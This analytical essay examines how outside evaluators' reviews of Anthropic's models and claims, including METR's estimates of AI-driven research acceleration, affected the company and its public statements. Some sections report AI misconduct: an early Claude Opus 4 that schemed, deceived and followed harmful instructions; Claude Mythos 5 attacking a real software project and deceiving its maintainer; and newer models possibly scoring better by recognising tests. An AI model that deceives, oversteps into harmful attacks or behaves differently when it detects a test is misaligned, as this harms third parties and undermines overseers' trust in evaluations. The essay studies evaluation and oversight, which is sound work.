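In the public version of the August report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

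METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of two" is accurate, but it would also describe 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

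METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not. METR mainly corrected the impression that the figure was well below the threshold.

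The correction did not appear until November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. From August until the correction, the only available account of how close Anthropic was to the threshold was the company's own.

Anthropic's power over the reviews shrank during the year. In May it could veto or redact METR's text, and METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic could still veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviewed another part of the August report, but it did neither. For the November review, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that Anthropic had used it.

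### METR's own estimate

In November, METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and also published its own assessment of how fast the company was moving. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence for that assessment. METR examined data on unreleased models from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 staff members. It neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

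METR judged overall, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the contrast. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and made a guess, which readers cannot check, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026.

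In informal Slack polls, employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

Suppose better methods contribute *m* to a model's rate of progress and more training compute contributes *c*, for a total of *m* + *c*. For the total to double while *c* stays the same, the contribution from methods has to rise to 2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*. If methods and compute had contributed equally before, that is three times the earlier rate.

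Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for output rising two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the labour estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner. This makes the employees' answer less absurd than it sounds but doesn't confirm it, because the inputs are rough and the employees voted with emoji.

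Anthropic's evidence also changed minds at METR. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time of the Hugging Face investigation, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An evaluator with less access would probably have published a lower estimate and been less alarmed.

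In a statement that ETV Bharat quoted, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it changed its account of the threshold as it revised the prospectus. Zinner compares the three versions. Placed beside the other events, they give this sequence:

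| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22 | In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic sees no sustained doubling due to AI |
| October 26 | In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened, and that it may imminently meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review and its own assessment |
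| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and says that Mythos 5.2 does not itself seem to meet the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR may well have contributed to the last step. Anthropic had to read the assessment before November 5 to redact it, so it probably knew METR's conclusion when it filed the November 2 version. Once METR published, Anthropic would also have found it awkward to keep telling investors that no current model exceeded the threshold. It deleted that sentence on November 10.

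There are other explanations. METR's figures came from Anthropic, whose own researchers were analysing the same data and could have reached the conclusion on their own. American securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives it a strong reason to be frank whatever an evaluator thinks. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that companies often revise these documents in response to comments from the securities regulator, and sometimes because the business has changed.

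Anthropic also gave a different reason from METR's. It based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, while METR had measured progress up to October. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic had stopped METR from describing. Anthropic's verdict was clearer in November than in August, but readers couldn't check its basis.

Whatever prompted the verdict, it has had little visible effect on what Anthropic releases. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out four days after METR's report. At the threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and doing ambitious security research. The policy doesn't commit the company to a pause, and on November 10 Anthropic said it was still working out the implications.

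### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the Claude 4 system card when it launched Claude Opus 4 that May.

Anthropic accepted that the early version had a serious fault: it too readily obeyed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company said it had largely fixed this before the release. Many of Apollo's tests used extreme scenarios, and Apollo thought the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

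Anthropic never released the version that Apollo warned against, so in a sense it followed the advice. But its own testers had found the same fault in early versions, so it already had good reason to fix it. Apollo's warning may have made the fix more urgent or more thorough, or it may have changed nothing. Anthropic relied on its own tests to conclude that the fix had worked in the final model, so customers had only Anthropic's judgement of the model they could buy.

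### Mythos Preview's hacking ability

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it said the model had made a leap in hacking ability. This warning also advertised the model, so some people suspected exaggeration. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

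Epoch AI thus confirmed one half of the claim and left the other unresolved. It mainly contributed a separate analysis of public evidence, so it could not correct for unfavourable results that Anthropic had not published.

Epoch AI's review doesn't seem to have affected the release. Anthropic had restricted the model two months before the review, and it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9. Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had held such models back from February until it had stronger safeguards against hacking, and had probably sacrificed much of its lead over rivals as a result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the full statement. Amodei was answering a critic and listing Anthropic's sacrifices, so he had a reason to emphasise them. He didn't mention any outside evaluation as a reason for the restriction or the launch.

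### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic agreed about the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. Both published accounts of it in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute said no harm resulted.

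*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought everything was simulated. Ignorance of the harm is not a good explanation either, because the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The test ran with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off, so it shows more about the model's inclinations than about what an ordinary customer would encounter.

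Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from better detection of tests. Even if the whole improvement is real, the incident may not have caused it. A developer has many other reasons to train a model not to attack strangers, and some of the newer models may have been well into training by July.

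### Chatbots' answers about voting

Testers did not need anyone's permission to check chatbots before the American midterm elections in November 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

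Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The objection is reasonable in principle, since a voter would use the website. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the website, which, if correct, makes the objection much weaker. Anyone can check this by asking Claude the same questions there.

Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Of the companies' responses in these cases, this comes closest to fixing a product after an outside complaint, but the only evidence is Microsoft's statement. A second test with new questions would have shown whether the fix worked, and a comparison with chatbots whose makers had not promised improvements would have helped rule out ordinary updates as the explanation.

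### How the cases meet the four conditions

Measured against the four conditions that the economics of certification suggested for a useful second judge, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Separate evidence | Known engagement | Publication without consent | Audience able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May review | Partly, from METR's own tests and public use | METR was free to mention the review while it was under way | No, Anthropic had a veto | Mainly Anthropic |
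| METR's November assessment | Unpublished data, but all from Anthropic | No public register | Conclusions yes, evidence no | Anthropic, investors and legislators |
| Apollo on Opus 4 | Yes, its own tests | Public only at launch | Never put to the test, since Anthropic published the advice | Anthropic, before release |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | No, it reanalysed public evidence | No engagement needed | Yes | Companies worried about hacking |
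| UK institute on Mythos 5 | Yes | The institute described the test three months later | The institute publishes its own reports | Anthropic and governments |
| Election answers | Yes | No engagement needed | Yes | Voters and chatbot makers |

The election test did best, and its subject was the easiest to check. Anyone could question the chatbots, and election offices publish the correct answers. Outsiders had far less control when the subject was an unreleased model or the pace of research inside a company.

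Unusually, METR could say publicly that it was carrying out the May review, so people might have noticed if Anthropic had used its veto over the report. This safeguard is a weak substitute for a register because it depends on METR choosing to speak, but it only disadvantages a developer that has something to hide.

### Customers, insurers, investors and the public

A finding could matter to a buyer even if the developer changes nothing. The election test gave voters a reason to check Claude's answers or ask someone else, and 21% of American adults said in an AP-NORC poll that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. But there are no figures on whether people switched chatbots afterwards. METR's reviews gave customers little help in choosing a model, because the pace of Anthropic's research has no obvious bearing on which model does a job best.

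None of the published accounts of these cases names a government department that cancelled a purchase, a company that changed supplier, or an insurer that raised a premium or refused cover. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, since buyers and insurers rarely publish their reasons. A purchasing contract that required a satisfactory outside review, or an insurance policy whose premium depended on one, would be much better evidence of influence than a company's praise for the evaluator.

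Investors at least had METR's report in time to use it. Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78 on November 10, five days after the report, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The top of that range would value the company at about $1.02 trillion, which is more than its $965 billion valuation in May but only about half of the $2 trillion reported before Anthropic began presenting the offer to investors.

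We can infer almost nothing about METR's influence from the price, because Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the same filing, nearly all for computing, and was still making an operating loss. Even the direction of any effect is unclear, since an investor might worry about a company that has crossed its own safety threshold or might welcome the news that its research is moving twice as fast.

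Specialists changed their minds by different amounts. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. That may be the most useful response an outside audience could make to a redacted report, because it would give legislators evidence that METR can't publish.

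An effect on the wider public is harder to find. In the AP-NORC poll, published in October before METR's report, most American adults already thought AI was developing too fast. A later poll showing the same majority would therefore be weak evidence of METR's influence. To measure that influence, a pollster would need to show the finding to some people and withhold it from others.

### Disagreements that never become public

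Readers can count only published disagreements. Suppose evaluators reject a developer's conclusion in four of ten reviews, and the developer blocks publication of three of those four. The public then sees seven reviews and one disagreement, so the evaluators appear to reject 14% of conclusions when they reject 40%.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in its March, May and November reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, and the bluntness of the May review suggests that METR wasn't looking for reasons to agree. But the published record would look the same if other evaluators had reached harsher conclusions under stricter contracts that kept them from publishing. The number of unpublished reviews, at Anthropic or anywhere else, isn't public.

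Selection also makes comparisons between developers unfair, because counting published criticisms favors companies that don't admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's models or claims appear in all of these cases, partly because it admits evaluators and publishes long reports about its own faults. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August.

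Even when a developer makes a change after a published disagreement, the evaluator may not have caused it, because developers and evaluators often notice the same problem at the same time. The two versions of METR's May review are among the better evidence available because they link particular corrections to particular objections. OpenAI's published response to its outside reviewers on gpt-oss did something similar. If developers routinely published these links and recorded what they had already planned to do before the evaluation, readers could separate the evaluator's influence from fixes that were already under way.
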